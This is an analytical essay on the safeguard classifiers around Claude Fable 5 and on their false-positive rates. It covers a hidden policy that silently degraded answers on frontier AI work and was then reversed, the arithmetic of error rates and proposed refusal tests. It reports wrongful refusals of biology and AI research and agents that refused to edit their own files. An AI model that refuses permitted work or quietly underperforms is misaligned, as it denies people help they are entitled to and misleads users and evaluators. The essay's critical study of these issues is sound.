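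The system card also mentions a filter against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer guide has no distillation category, and the nearest appears to be reasoning extraction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, assumes that a strong model's reasoning is unusually good training material for other models, which may explain the connection. If so, a company that collected enough of it could copy some of the model's abilities without doing the research behind them.

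This filter can easily catch people who aren't copying anything. Researchers who use a model to grade answers often ask it to fill in a "reasoning" field before giving a verdict, so that they can check the grading. Anthropic lists such fields among the common triggers, and the wording may be in a tool description that the researcher never looked at. The company offers summaries of the model's thinking instead, which are probably enough for most purposes. But someone studying whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour may need the original text. In that case the filter is working as intended but blocking a legitimate user, and the refusal normally stands because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category.

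### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

The system card's safety reason is that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though Anthropic says it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. The card's commercial reason is that Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a classifier enforces the ban against those most willing to ignore it. The developer guide gives only the commercial reason, describing such help as "restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms".

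Anthropic also cited national security in June. A spokesperson said the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips and so erode an American lead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Each reason would justify a different filter. If Anthropic worried only about weak safeguards elsewhere, it could exempt developers with strong ones. If it worried only about foreign adversaries, it could check customers' identities and exempt, for example, a university in Ohio. A company protecting its market would want to block every competitor, however careful or friendly. The rule in the developer guide looks most like this last filter.

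Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic had it backwards. If the aim was to slow self-improving AI, he said, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it, because then the frontier would not move. Anthropic's likely answer is in an essay summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, where the company said it would not pause alone because that would let the "least cautious" developers catch up. The position is coherent, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

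Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, argues that a company may reasonably refuse to let rivals use its best product to build competing ones, even if its reasons mix safety and self-interest. That seems right, but the company's motive affects how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. A provider can justify blocking a great many honest biologists to avoid a small chance of an engineered pandemic, but blocking honest researchers to avoid losing some customers to a rival is much harder to defend.

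Mowshowitz also points out a tension in the safety case. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's research staff and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. Yet Anthropic considered the model useful enough to keep from rivals. Both judgements could be correct, since a tool might save a competitor some months of work without doubling anyone's speed. But in that case, failing to block a request would do fairly modest harm.

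Anthropic told Fortune that a ban on building competing models is standard across the industry. A ban in a contract is different from a filter that checks every request, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced such a filter. They also don't seem to have published how often their models refuse machine-learning work, so it is unclear whether they block less than Anthropic or only disclose less.

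### The hidden safeguard and its reversal

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, its announcement listed filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback. The restriction on frontier model development appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Under that restriction, Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less well, and Anthropic would not notify users.

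The card named several ways to do this. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model processed it. It could also use a steering vector, which pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of the model to change its behaviour. The card ruled out a secret switch to a weaker model, although some news reports described one.

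Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted open-source developers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Lambert called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer would get worse help with the AI part of their work. The policy's stated target was narrower than that, but nobody outside the company could have checked which requests the filter affected.

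Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic apologised and changed the policy. "We made the wrong trade-off," it said in a statement quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It would now visibly switch flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, as it did in biology, and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card the next day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

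### Why Anthropic hid it, and what critics replied

Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, because they learn from each block that an attempt has failed. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Attackers learn less from a hidden filter, so the company said it could target the filter more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". When it made the filter visible, it warned that more harmless requests would trigger it until the classifier improved.

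This trade-off is probably real. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden safeguards are harder to defeat, Anthropic did not use them against biological weapons and cyberattacks, where more is at stake. One possible reason is that a deliberately poor answer could hurt an honest user in those fields, for example by falsely convincing a hospital's security team that its network is secure. The same objection applies to giving deliberately poor answers to someone testing whether an AI system is safe.

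*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, also objects that users cannot report a false positive they cannot see. Complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more precise, and a hidden filter would cut off that information. The filter could also expand to more topics, and users who noticed worse answers could not tell why.

Hidden degradation also corrupts experiments. Suppose a laboratory tests Fable 5 on a set of machine-learning tasks, and a hidden filter affects a fraction h of them and lowers the success rate on those tasks by d percentage points. The overall score then falls by

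h × d.

If the filter affected a fifth of the tasks and lowered success on them by 30 points, the score would drop by 6 points. For comparison, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line programming. So the filter could hide the difference between two generations of models, and the laboratory could not correct for it without knowing h and d. When fallbacks are visible, the laboratory can report the affected tasks separately.

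Will Brown, research lead at the open-source AI company Prime Intellect, told WIRED that secret degradation could have hindered outside firms that test frontier models for safety and reliability. He added that without notice, developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules. Understanding AI reported the same worry about academics who benchmark models.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic hid the filter to affect fewer people, but argues that it had the opposite effect. If the filter alters 0.03% of requests but the people behind 3% of requests suspect that theirs were altered, the suspicion does more harm than visibly downgrading 0.3% of requests would. The 3% and 0.3% are only illustrations, but the argument is persuasive because a researcher who gets one odd answer about training code has to decide whether to trust the rest.

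Mowshowitz also says that every AI company already uses training to restrain its models in ways users can't see. This is true, but training poses a different problem for a researcher. It affects the model that everyone uses, so an ordinary benchmark will pick up its effects. The hidden safeguard switched on for some requests and not others, under a rule that only Anthropic could inspect.

### What the traffic figure means

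In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some secondary reports give 0.05%, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reproduces the full original passage, which gives 0.03%. Anthropic removed the estimate when it revised the card on 11 June and does not seem to have published a new one. Anthropic says the visible filter is broader, so 0.03% can't be taken as the current rate.

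The 0.03% figure was an average over all users, like Anthropic's launch figure for all its filters. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected about 3%. The lower figure is more likely because AI developers tend to be heavy users, but either would matter a lot to those organisations.

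The estimate also says nothing about how many of the affected requests were legitimate. Let b be the share of all traffic that the filter blocks, w the share of those blocks that are wrong, and q the share of all traffic that consists of permitted machine-learning work. Then

false positive rate for machine-learning work = b × w / q.

If b is 0.03% and half the blocks are wrong, the wrongful refusal rate is 1.5% when permitted machine-learning work makes up 1% of traffic, and 15% when it makes up 0.1%. Anthropic has published neither w nor q, so the 0.03% figure is consistent with both a filter that researchers hardly notice and one that makes the model unreliable for them.

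Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives" in the categories where it charges for blocks, which include frontier development and reasoning extraction. Those false positives could still be a large share of the blocks. If a filter blocks 300 requests in a million and 150 of those blocks are mistakes, few requests are wrongly blocked, but half the blocks are wrong. Anthropic would also need to publish the number of blocks and explain how it decides that a block was a mistake.

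### Reports of blocked research

David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, has reported false blocks on queries about papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said the answers were so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. The block did little damage, but it also supports the critics, because an experienced user did not detect a weaker model from the quality of its work.

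Mowshowitz could not get Fable 5 to discuss its own system card, although Opus 4.8 "did a fine job" with it. The card has long passages on biological weapons and hacking, so the filters for those topics may well have been responsible. Someone who studies AI risk can trigger every filter at once because the field's documents describe the dangers.

Some refusals of AI research come from the model itself and have nothing to do with these filters. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out machine-learning research on a single graphics card, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the agent's own working files for untrusted code that might contain malware, and refused to edit them. These runs ended with no changes to the training script and no trained model. The team changed the opening instructions for all the agents to prevent such refusals, but did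 not publish how often they happened.

All of these reports are believable, and together they show that false blocks happen, but we can't tell from them how often, because people post about surprising blocks and rarely mention the requests that went through.

### Where frontier development ends

Critics also argue that no filter could separate frontier development from safety research well, because the two overlap. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives three examples of safety work that is close to frontier development: choosing safer data for a model's initial training, changing its behaviour in later training, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do. The safety researchers consulted for the essay were reluctant to use Fable 5, and almost none of them could tell whether the filter would affect their work.

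The overlap varies a lot between these fields. Much interpretability work consists of running a finished model and studying its activations, which is quite different from building a pretraining pipeline, so blocking it would plainly be a mistake. But a team that wants to know whether safer training data produces a safer model has to train one, and needs the same kind of pipeline as a commercial laboratory. The main difference may be scale, and code for training on eight chips can look much like code for training on eight thousand.

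As in biology, the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. AI research requests should be easier to judge, though, because a frontier training run needs a very large number of chips, and few organisations have them. A provider that knows who the customer is could therefore rule out most academics as frontier developers without examining their code.

Anthropic's consumer terms don't help researchers work out which requests the classifier is meant to block. As the essay quotes them, the terms forbid using the service to build competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this could cover a student's spam filter. The classifier is evidently meant to be much narrower, but Anthropic has published only the three examples in the system card, so researchers have to guess the rest.

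### The closest things to a measurement

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse to help with AI safety research by giving them single requests for help with code that has a clear safety purpose. It reported that Mythos 5 refused less often than any model it had tested before, and that Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5 and still less often than all the older models.

This is good evidence that the underlying model seldom refuses to help with safety research, but much weaker evidence about the filter. The result was already in the system card when the safeguard was hidden, and a hidden safeguard produces no refusals to count. Anthropic's list of changes to the card on 11 June includes no new run with the visible filter. The requests also have an obvious safety purpose, whereas the hard cases involve safety work that looks like ordinary model training.

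On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general programming test, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. That is far above the launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic did not say which filters were responsible, and cybersecurity filters probably account for many of the refusals. But a research engineer who expects interruptions in one session out of twenty could meet them several times as often.

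There is some evidence in the other direction. Fable 5 came first on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems that includes machine-learning research such as designing new training methods. Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its safeguards on, so the safeguards must have allowed a good deal of difficult technical work. But Anthropic did not give separate results for the machine-learning problems, and it published the score before it replaced the hidden safeguard.

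### A test that would supply the missing rate

The missing test could copy the design of existing refusal benchmarks, but it would need new prompts. Marshall and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which pairs hostile requests about weapons, political violence and other crimes with harmless counterparts, and scores models on both. They also cite OR-Bench, which was used to compare 32 models. Those that blocked more toxic requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. The subjects they describe do not include frontier model development.

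A test of refusals in AI research could use groups of three matched requests, as RefusalBench did for protein design. In one group, each request might ask for help fixing a bug in training code. The first would come from a course exercise with a small model, the second from a study of safer training data, and the third from a company building a frontier model. The three should match in length and vocabulary. Other groups would cover evaluation, interpretability, chip programming and requests for a model's reasoning.

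People outside the AI companies should label each request using the provider's published rules before anyone runs it. If the rules don't settle a case, they should note that in the label, since a block on an ambiguous request is not clearly a false positive. The testers would then send every request several times to Fable and to Opus 4.8, the model that took over flagged requests in June. If Opus answers a request that Fable's filter blocks, the filter is responsible, not a general reluctance in the model. For each reply, the testers would record the date, the category of any block and the model that wrote the answer.

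Such a test would need many different requests. By the formula applied to BioFirewall's results, if none of 100 independent harmless requests were blocked, the true block rate could still be as high as about 3%. Confirming a rate as low as 0.03% would take about 10,000 requests. Researchers can therefore use such a test to find out whether the filter will disrupt their work, but not to check a provider's figure for all its traffic.

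Testers should also grade the quality of the answers, without knowing which model wrote them. A count of refusals would have missed the June safeguard. If Fable did clearly better than Opus on ordinary programming but no better on machine-learning tasks of similar difficulty, and reported no fallbacks, that would be a reason to suspect hidden degradation, though not proof, because a model can be weaker in one subject.

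A second version should give an agent a whole project to work on, since a filter may react to files as well as to the request. Most of this material could be public, because a request for help with training code isn't dangerous in the way a request about a pathogen can be. Testers should keep some of it private so that providers can't pass the test just by tuning their filters to the published part.

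Outsiders could do all of this for a modest sum, but they cannot find out what share of real blocks are mistakes, because only the provider has the blocked requests. Anthropic could draw a random sample of those requests, with the customers' permission, and have independent machine-learning researchers judge whether each block was a mistake.

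## Comparing providers' error rates with researchers' experience

Anthropic counts mistaken blocks in its own traffic, and its figures are far lower than the benchmarks'. In September 2026 the company reportedly said that false positives in biology, distillation and frontier model development were below 0.1%, and that 99.7% of its app users would be unaffected when it began charging for blocks in those areas. In LatchBio's tests at around the same time, Fable 5.1 refused nearly all the tasks on therapeutics and biosecurity. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) described users whose harmless requests tripped the filter over the summer and whose sessions sometimes stopped mid-task.

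Both accounts can be true, because they divide the blocks by different totals and disagree about which blocks are mistakes.

### What the September figures counted

Anthropic announced the charges on 24 September, but the entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) includes neither percentage. It mentions only "low volumes of false positives". Anthropic also uses this phrase in its developer guide, and it is compatible with a high error rate.

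The guide also says the list of charged categories may change as the company keeps measuring its "false positive rates", so Anthropic evidently calculates rates too. It hasn't published what it divides by, which leaves three main candidates for the denominator of the 0.1%.

If the error rate is mistaken blocks divided by all blocks, it is a false discovery rate, and fewer than one block in a thousand would be wrong. That is hard to believe in biology. In August Anthropic said that false positives would "inevitably" remain, because the filter's safety margin still catches some very low-risk requests.

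Dividing wrongful refusals in biology by permitted biology requests would give a false positive rate for the field. That rate could conceivably be below 0.1% if most permitted requests are health questions and homework. A rate that low for professional work would conflict with the outside tests, unless Anthropic considers nearly all the requests in those tests forbidden.

If Anthropic divided by requests on all subjects, a figure below 0.1% would be easy to reach, since most requests have nothing to do with biology or AI development. This reading also fits the phrase "low volumes" best and is probably right, but only Anthropic can confirm it.

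The 99.7% figure is the share of users unaffected by the new charges, not the share who are never blocked. Under the September rules, Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity block that arrives before any output, so a user who meets only such blocks counts as unaffected, however many there are. The figure covers only the apps, although the new charges apply on every platform and many automated research pipelines use the API. The remaining 0.3% is 3,000 people in every million. Some of them are presumably the attackers the filters are meant to stop, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how many.

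### One set of blocks, several rates

As an invented example, suppose 50,000 users each send a model 20 permitted requests, for a total of 1,000,000. One hundred of these users are biologists, and their 2,000 requests are the only ones that concern professional biology. The filter blocks 600 of those 2,000 and no other permitted request. That is 30% of the biologists' requests, so practically every biologist will have at least one blocked.

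| What is counted | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted requests on all subjects that the filter blocks | 600 / 1,000,000 | 0.06% |
| Permitted professional biology requests that the filter blocks | 600 / 2,000 | 30% |
| Users who meet at least one wrongful block | 100 / 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Biologists who meet at least one wrongful block | 100 / 100 | 100% |

A provider with this filter could truthfully report an error rate below 0.1% and say that 99.8% of users never had a request wrongly blocked, even though the model is unreliable for every biologist's work.

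As with Anthropic's 0.03% estimate for AI research, what an overall rate means for one field depends on the field's share of traffic. If the overall rate is 0.1%, a field that sends 10% of all permitted requests can have a false positive rate of at most 1%. The rate could be as high as 50% for a field that sends 0.2% of them, and 100% for a field that sends 0.1% or less. The overall rate is therefore reassuring for programmers, who send a large share of requests, but virologists send so few that they can learn almost nothing from it about their own rate.

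A filter's error rate can look much higher when counted by session than by request, because one session can include many requests. If an AI agent calls the model 200 times per run and each call has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 18% of runs will have at least one wrongful block.

Fallbacks can instead make the count too low. When a developer uses Anthropic's server-side fallback and the filter blocks a request, the API normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does this so that customers don't pay for attempts that the filter would predictably block again. A count of blocks misses those later requests because no model declines them. If the filter wrongly blocks the first of 20 requests, the log may show one block in 20, or 5%, although the weaker fallback model answered all 20.

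### Adding the harmful requests

The example so far leaves out attackers, and the false discovery rate depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose they send 100 harmful requests on top of the million permitted ones, and the filter catches 95. It has then blocked 695 requests, of which 600 were legitimate:

false discovery rate = 600 / (600 + 95) = 86%.

Now suppose they send 60,000 harmful requests and the filter again catches 95% of them, or 57,000. The false discovery rate falls to 600 / 57,600, or about 1%. The filter is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart and still blocks 30% of biologists' requests.

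The real categories probably differ in this way. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked "multiple accounts" over work that could support biological weapons. Distillation happens on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The comparison is rough, because the number of accounts Anthropic closes is different from the number of harmful requests that reach its filters. Still, a block for distillation seems much more likely to have hit an attacker than a block in biology.

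A single figure for several categories would hide this difference. If 600 of the biology filter's 695 blocks were mistaken, and 600 of the distillation filter's 57,600, the combined false discovery rate would be about 2%, because distillation supplies nearly all the blocks. A biologist who used that 2% to estimate the chance that a biology block was mistaken would be too low by a factor of more than 40.

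A provider can reasonably use the 0.06% rate to judge whether its filters spoil the product for the average customer. A biologist choosing a model needs the 30% rate. The false discovery rate matters most for deciding whether to charge for blocked requests, since it is the share of them that should have gone through.

### Blocks that the rules intend

Providers and researchers also disagree about which blocks count as errors, so choosing the right denominator for the error rate would not settle the dispute. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content that its rules don't restrict. If its rules restrict a vaccine researcher's virology request, Anthropic can count the block as correct even though the researcher considers it a wrongful refusal.

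This can change the error rates in the example as much as the choice of denominator did. Suppose the provider reviews the 600 blocked requests and decides that 550 fall under its restrictions. It removes those 550 from the permitted requests and counts the other 50 as mistakes. The overall rate drops from 0.06% to 0.005%, and the rate for permitted professional biology drops from 30% to 50 / 1,450, or 3.4%, even though the biologists still lose 600 of their 2,000 requests.

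So a provider can lower its false positive rate by restricting more subjects, with no change to the classifier. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this to improve its figures, and its August revision exempted more harmless uses. But the definition makes it risky to compare false positive rates between models. Because Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 narrower filters, a block on a general virology question would have counted as a mistake on that model but may count as correct on Fable 5. Even if Fable 5 had the lower false positive rate, it could still obstruct a virologist more.

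It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the safety margin's deliberate blocks as mistakes in its September figure. If it didn't, the figure understates how often the filter stops work that the company considers very low-risk.

In AI research the boundary is even less clear, because Anthropic restricts help with "competing AI models". If a university releases models that people can use instead of Claude, reviewers might disagree about whether a block on its training code was a mistake. An error rate for this category means little unless Anthropic publishes how its reviewers decide such cases.

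### The launch figure of under 5% of sessions

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This trigger rate includes correct blocks, so the filters wrongly interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions across all users. But for a group that accounts for less than 5% of sessions, the share wrongly interrupted could be as high as 100%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that biologists run 1,000 of 100,000 sessions. If the filters interrupt 950 of those and 3,500 of the rest, they trigger in about 4.5% of all sessions but 95% of the biologists'. A similar gap is likely, since the June filter sent most biology requests to the weaker model.

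The sample may not have been typical either. Anthropic published its figures on launch day and referred to "early data", so the sessions presumably came mostly from people with access before the public release. Several of the early testers it named, such as the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, would rarely have asked about pathogens. The public, which includes more students and patients, might well have triggered the June biology filter more often.

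Anthropic also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. But the hidden safeguard on frontier AI development weakened answers without any fallback, so the sessions it affected would have counted among those with none. Anthropic estimated that there were very few such sessions, so they hardly change the total, but the claim about performance was wrong for the AI developers affected.

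The June launch figure is also a poor guide to the current trigger rate. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after the launch and restored it around 1 July with another classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This percentage covers only attacks of one kind and doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks honest users; a classifier that blocked every request would score 100%. The July classifier probably raised the trigger rate somewhat and the August biology update lowered it.

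### What a provider would have to publish

To settle the matter, a provider would need to publish the following counts for a stated period, separately for each field, type of user and model:

- requests received, and how many of them the classifier blocked
- blocked requests that the provider's own rules permit
- requests that a weaker model answered, including later ones in the same conversation
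- users who met at least one block, and how many users there were in total

Separate figures for each model matter because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to how capable it is. Its developer guide lists six models with classifiers, from Fable 5.1 down to the small, fast Haiku 5.5. An average over all six could look good simply because most traffic goes to models with looser filters.

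A breakdown by type of user should at least separate the public from research organisations, and app users from API users. Counting people on the API used to be difficult because one business account may serve thousands of customers. Since 20 October, companies that resell access to Claude or build products on it have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, so Anthropic can now count individual users for the companies that do so.

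The provider would also have to explain how it decides that a block was a mistake. Relying on user complaints would miss the mistakes nobody reports. If the provider had another AI model apply the same written rules, it would find blocks where the classifier departed from the rules, but not blocks caused by overly broad rules. Outside specialists could catch more of the latter. Whoever does the labelling, the provider should publish the instructions, how often two reviewers agreed, and what happened to cases they couldn't decide.

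The work is manageable. A random sample of about 1,100 blocked requests in a category is enough to estimate that category's false discovery rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Estimating the false positive rate also requires a sample of the requests that went through, to estimate how many permitted requests the field sent altogether. Anthropic already keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, and has said that one purpose is to identify false positives. It then deletes nearly all of the data, so it would have to draw the samples as it goes along.

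Intended blocks on legitimate users are harder to count, but Anthropic has already vetted some biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them looser filters. The company could run the public filter on their requests without acting on the results, and record how many it would have blocked. Approved biologists probably send more dual-use requests than other biologists, so the estimate would be too high for biologists in general. It would still be the first estimate of how much legitimate research the rules themselves stop.

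Providers should publish the counts regularly, because an error rate can fall when researchers give up. If half the biologists in the example moved to another company's model, the 600 wrongful blocks would become 300 and the overall rate would fall from 0.06% to 0.03%, even though the filter had not changed. Readers could tell that the biologists had left only if the provider published the number of biology requests along with the rate.

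## Adding up the costs and finding who bears them

Wrongful refusals differ in cost, so counting them does not give the total. A student whose homework question goes to a weaker model may lose nothing, while a scientist whose overnight analysis stops at midnight may lose a day. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total for biology or AI research. The public evidence consists mainly of complaints, a few interviews and one small comparison of models. But a laboratory could measure most of the costs itself.

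### What a block can cost

A wrongful refusal most obviously wastes working time. The researcher has to notice the block, work out what happened, and then ask another model or do the task by hand. Staff can write down when a block stopped them and when they got back to the same point. This would work better than asking them to estimate the loss at the end of the year, because people remember the infuriating cases. The laboratory should also time similar tasks that went through, since a model's answer takes time to check and is sometimes wrong.

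When a block stops an agent overnight, the agent sits idle until someone checks on it. An agent that starts at seven in the evening and is blocked at eight will sit idle for eleven hours if its owner returns at seven in the morning. Multiplying those hours by a salary would overstate the loss, because the owner was asleep. The laboratory loses a day on the calendar, plus the time needed to restart. A lost day usually matters little, but it can matter a great deal just before a deadline. The software's logs normally record the start, the block and the restart, so this kind of delay is the easiest loss to measure.

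Measuring the harm from a fallback takes more work because a specialist has to grade both models' answers to the same real questions without knowing which model wrote which. As with hidden degradation, the average loss per task is the difference in grades multiplied by the share of tasks affected.

General benchmarks suggest that the loss is often small. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with the fallback answers included, 3.5 percent higher than Opus 4.8 alone. That understates the gap a little, since Opus wrote the fallback answers. It may understate the gap in biology by much more, because Fable 5's strength in biology is the reason Anthropic blocks it there.

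Developers also have to write code that recognises a refusal, passes the task to another model and resumes the work, and then test that code again when the filter changes. Time sheets would show how many hours this takes. Unpredictable filters make this coding and testing harder. Sørensen (2026) points out in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that developers may find it easier to build on a model with clear, blunt limits than on one that judges each case wisely but inconsistently.

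Research that nobody attempts leaves no log, and it lowers both the other recorded costs and a provider's error rate. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports experts' view that scientists mostly use language models as thought partners, to pull together the literature and suggest better questions. A refusal at that stage may put a researcher off an idea before a project begins. A study could look for this effect by comparing AI use among virologists and zebrafish biologists, since Fable 5.1 never refused zebrafish work in LatchBio's tests. Because the two fields differ in other ways, the study would have to track AI use in both before and after a change in the filter.

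Lost trust is partly measurable through cancelled subscriptions and the time people spend checking answers they would once have accepted. The accusation of "secret sabotage" that Goldman reported in June shows how quickly people can lose trust.

### Individual cases

LatchBio quotes a May 2026 complaint of daily frustration from Patrick Boyle, an experienced bioengineer. The complaint shows that he met the problem routinely, but it includes no count of refusals or hours, so it can't be used to estimate the problem's size.

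The best-documented case comes from the launch of Fable 5. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed a bug report about Claude Code. The filter had switched him to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he typed only "hello!". Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Famulare checked that the session contained no files or tool calls. The cause was therefore presumably something attached to the account or added by the software, and this was a false positive on any definition. While the fault lasted, Famulare effectively had no access to Fable 5 in Claude Code. The bug report doesn't show how many other accounts had the same fault.

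Claburn also quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, who complained on X that the filter flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The complaint is plausible because the filter was meant to block almost all biology. The quoted post is evidence of how broad the filter was, but very little evidence of how much harm it did. It doesn't include the full request or describe any harm, and Opus 4.8 would probably have answered a typical question about cancer well.

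In August 2026 a researcher with a deadline left Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, working overnight on a research task. It stopped with a notice that it could not display the content and that eligible researchers could apply for special access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. The researcher, who uses OpenAI's tools for genomics, teaching and planning laboratory work, described this on the company's forum in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. They had reported a similar problem a year earlier and were thinking of cancelling their subscription.

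This case shows that OpenAI's filters can also halt unattended work. But the post doesn't describe the task, so readers can't judge whether the block was a mistake or followed OpenAI's rules. It also doesn't mention whether the researcher missed the deadline.

In the Nigerian case, the government called for researchers to develop a vaccine after a resurgence of Lassa fever. The head of a laboratory that works with phages (viruses that infect bacteria) wanted to use the genetic diversity of local Lassa strains to choose epitopes, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognises. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the laboratory is now ready to put the epitopes on phages and test them as a vaccine.

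The researcher didn't give the date, the model versions or the wording of the requests. Lassa virus is on the US select agent list, so the developers may well have intended to block such requests, even from legitimate users. The project may have been delayed only briefly, since another model was available. Nobody has yet shown that the epitopes work, so it is also unclear whether DeepSeek helped as much as Claude or ChatGPT would have.

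Like the anecdotes from AI research, these cases come only from people who chose to complain. A survey of a random sample of scientists would correct for this, but there seems to be no publicly available survey of how often AI models refuse legitimate work or what the refusals cost. The nearest substitute is Teran's expert interviews from early 2026, which suggest that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use". Teran doesn't quantify "often", and the interviews covered the whole field of AI and biology.

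### Switching to an open-weight model

The DeepSeek episode raises the possibility that a blocked researcher can use another model. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) describe trying this in September with a question from their own field, clinical metagenomics, which identifies an infection by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Most of that material is human. One way to remove it is to burst the human cells with saponin, a soap-like plant compound, and destroy the released DNA with an enzyme. Constantinides and Quick asked several models to research how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty solutions.

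Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the method well, graded the reports.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min 0 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
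| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | |

Constantinides and Quick conclude that the open models gave answers as good as Opus's in less time for a few pennies. The grades support the claim about quality, but only three of the seven open-model runs were faster than Opus 5, and Kimi's runs cost between 61 and 99 cents. The ranking means little because DeepSeek's two grades differ by 25 points, as much as the best and worst answers in the table, and the test used one question and one grader, who may have known which model wrote each report. The test is still decent evidence that a biologist with a question like this can get a good answer without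 Anthropic's newest models. Opus 5 also gave a good answer, so a researcher with a working fallback to it would have lost very little.

Money is a small part of the burden of switching models. A laboratory has to connect the new model to its files and tools and test it on work with known answers. It may have to accept a weaker model, though perhaps not by much, since *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, put open models about four months behind the frontier. Patient records and unpublished sequences are a harder problem, because the laboratory must either trust another company with them or run the model on its own machines, which is expensive for large models.

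Attackers can also switch models. Marshall and colleagues found a few that answer nearly every dangerous question, which weakens the case for strict filters on the others. An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that, because of Chinese models, regulating AI in biology would only delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year.

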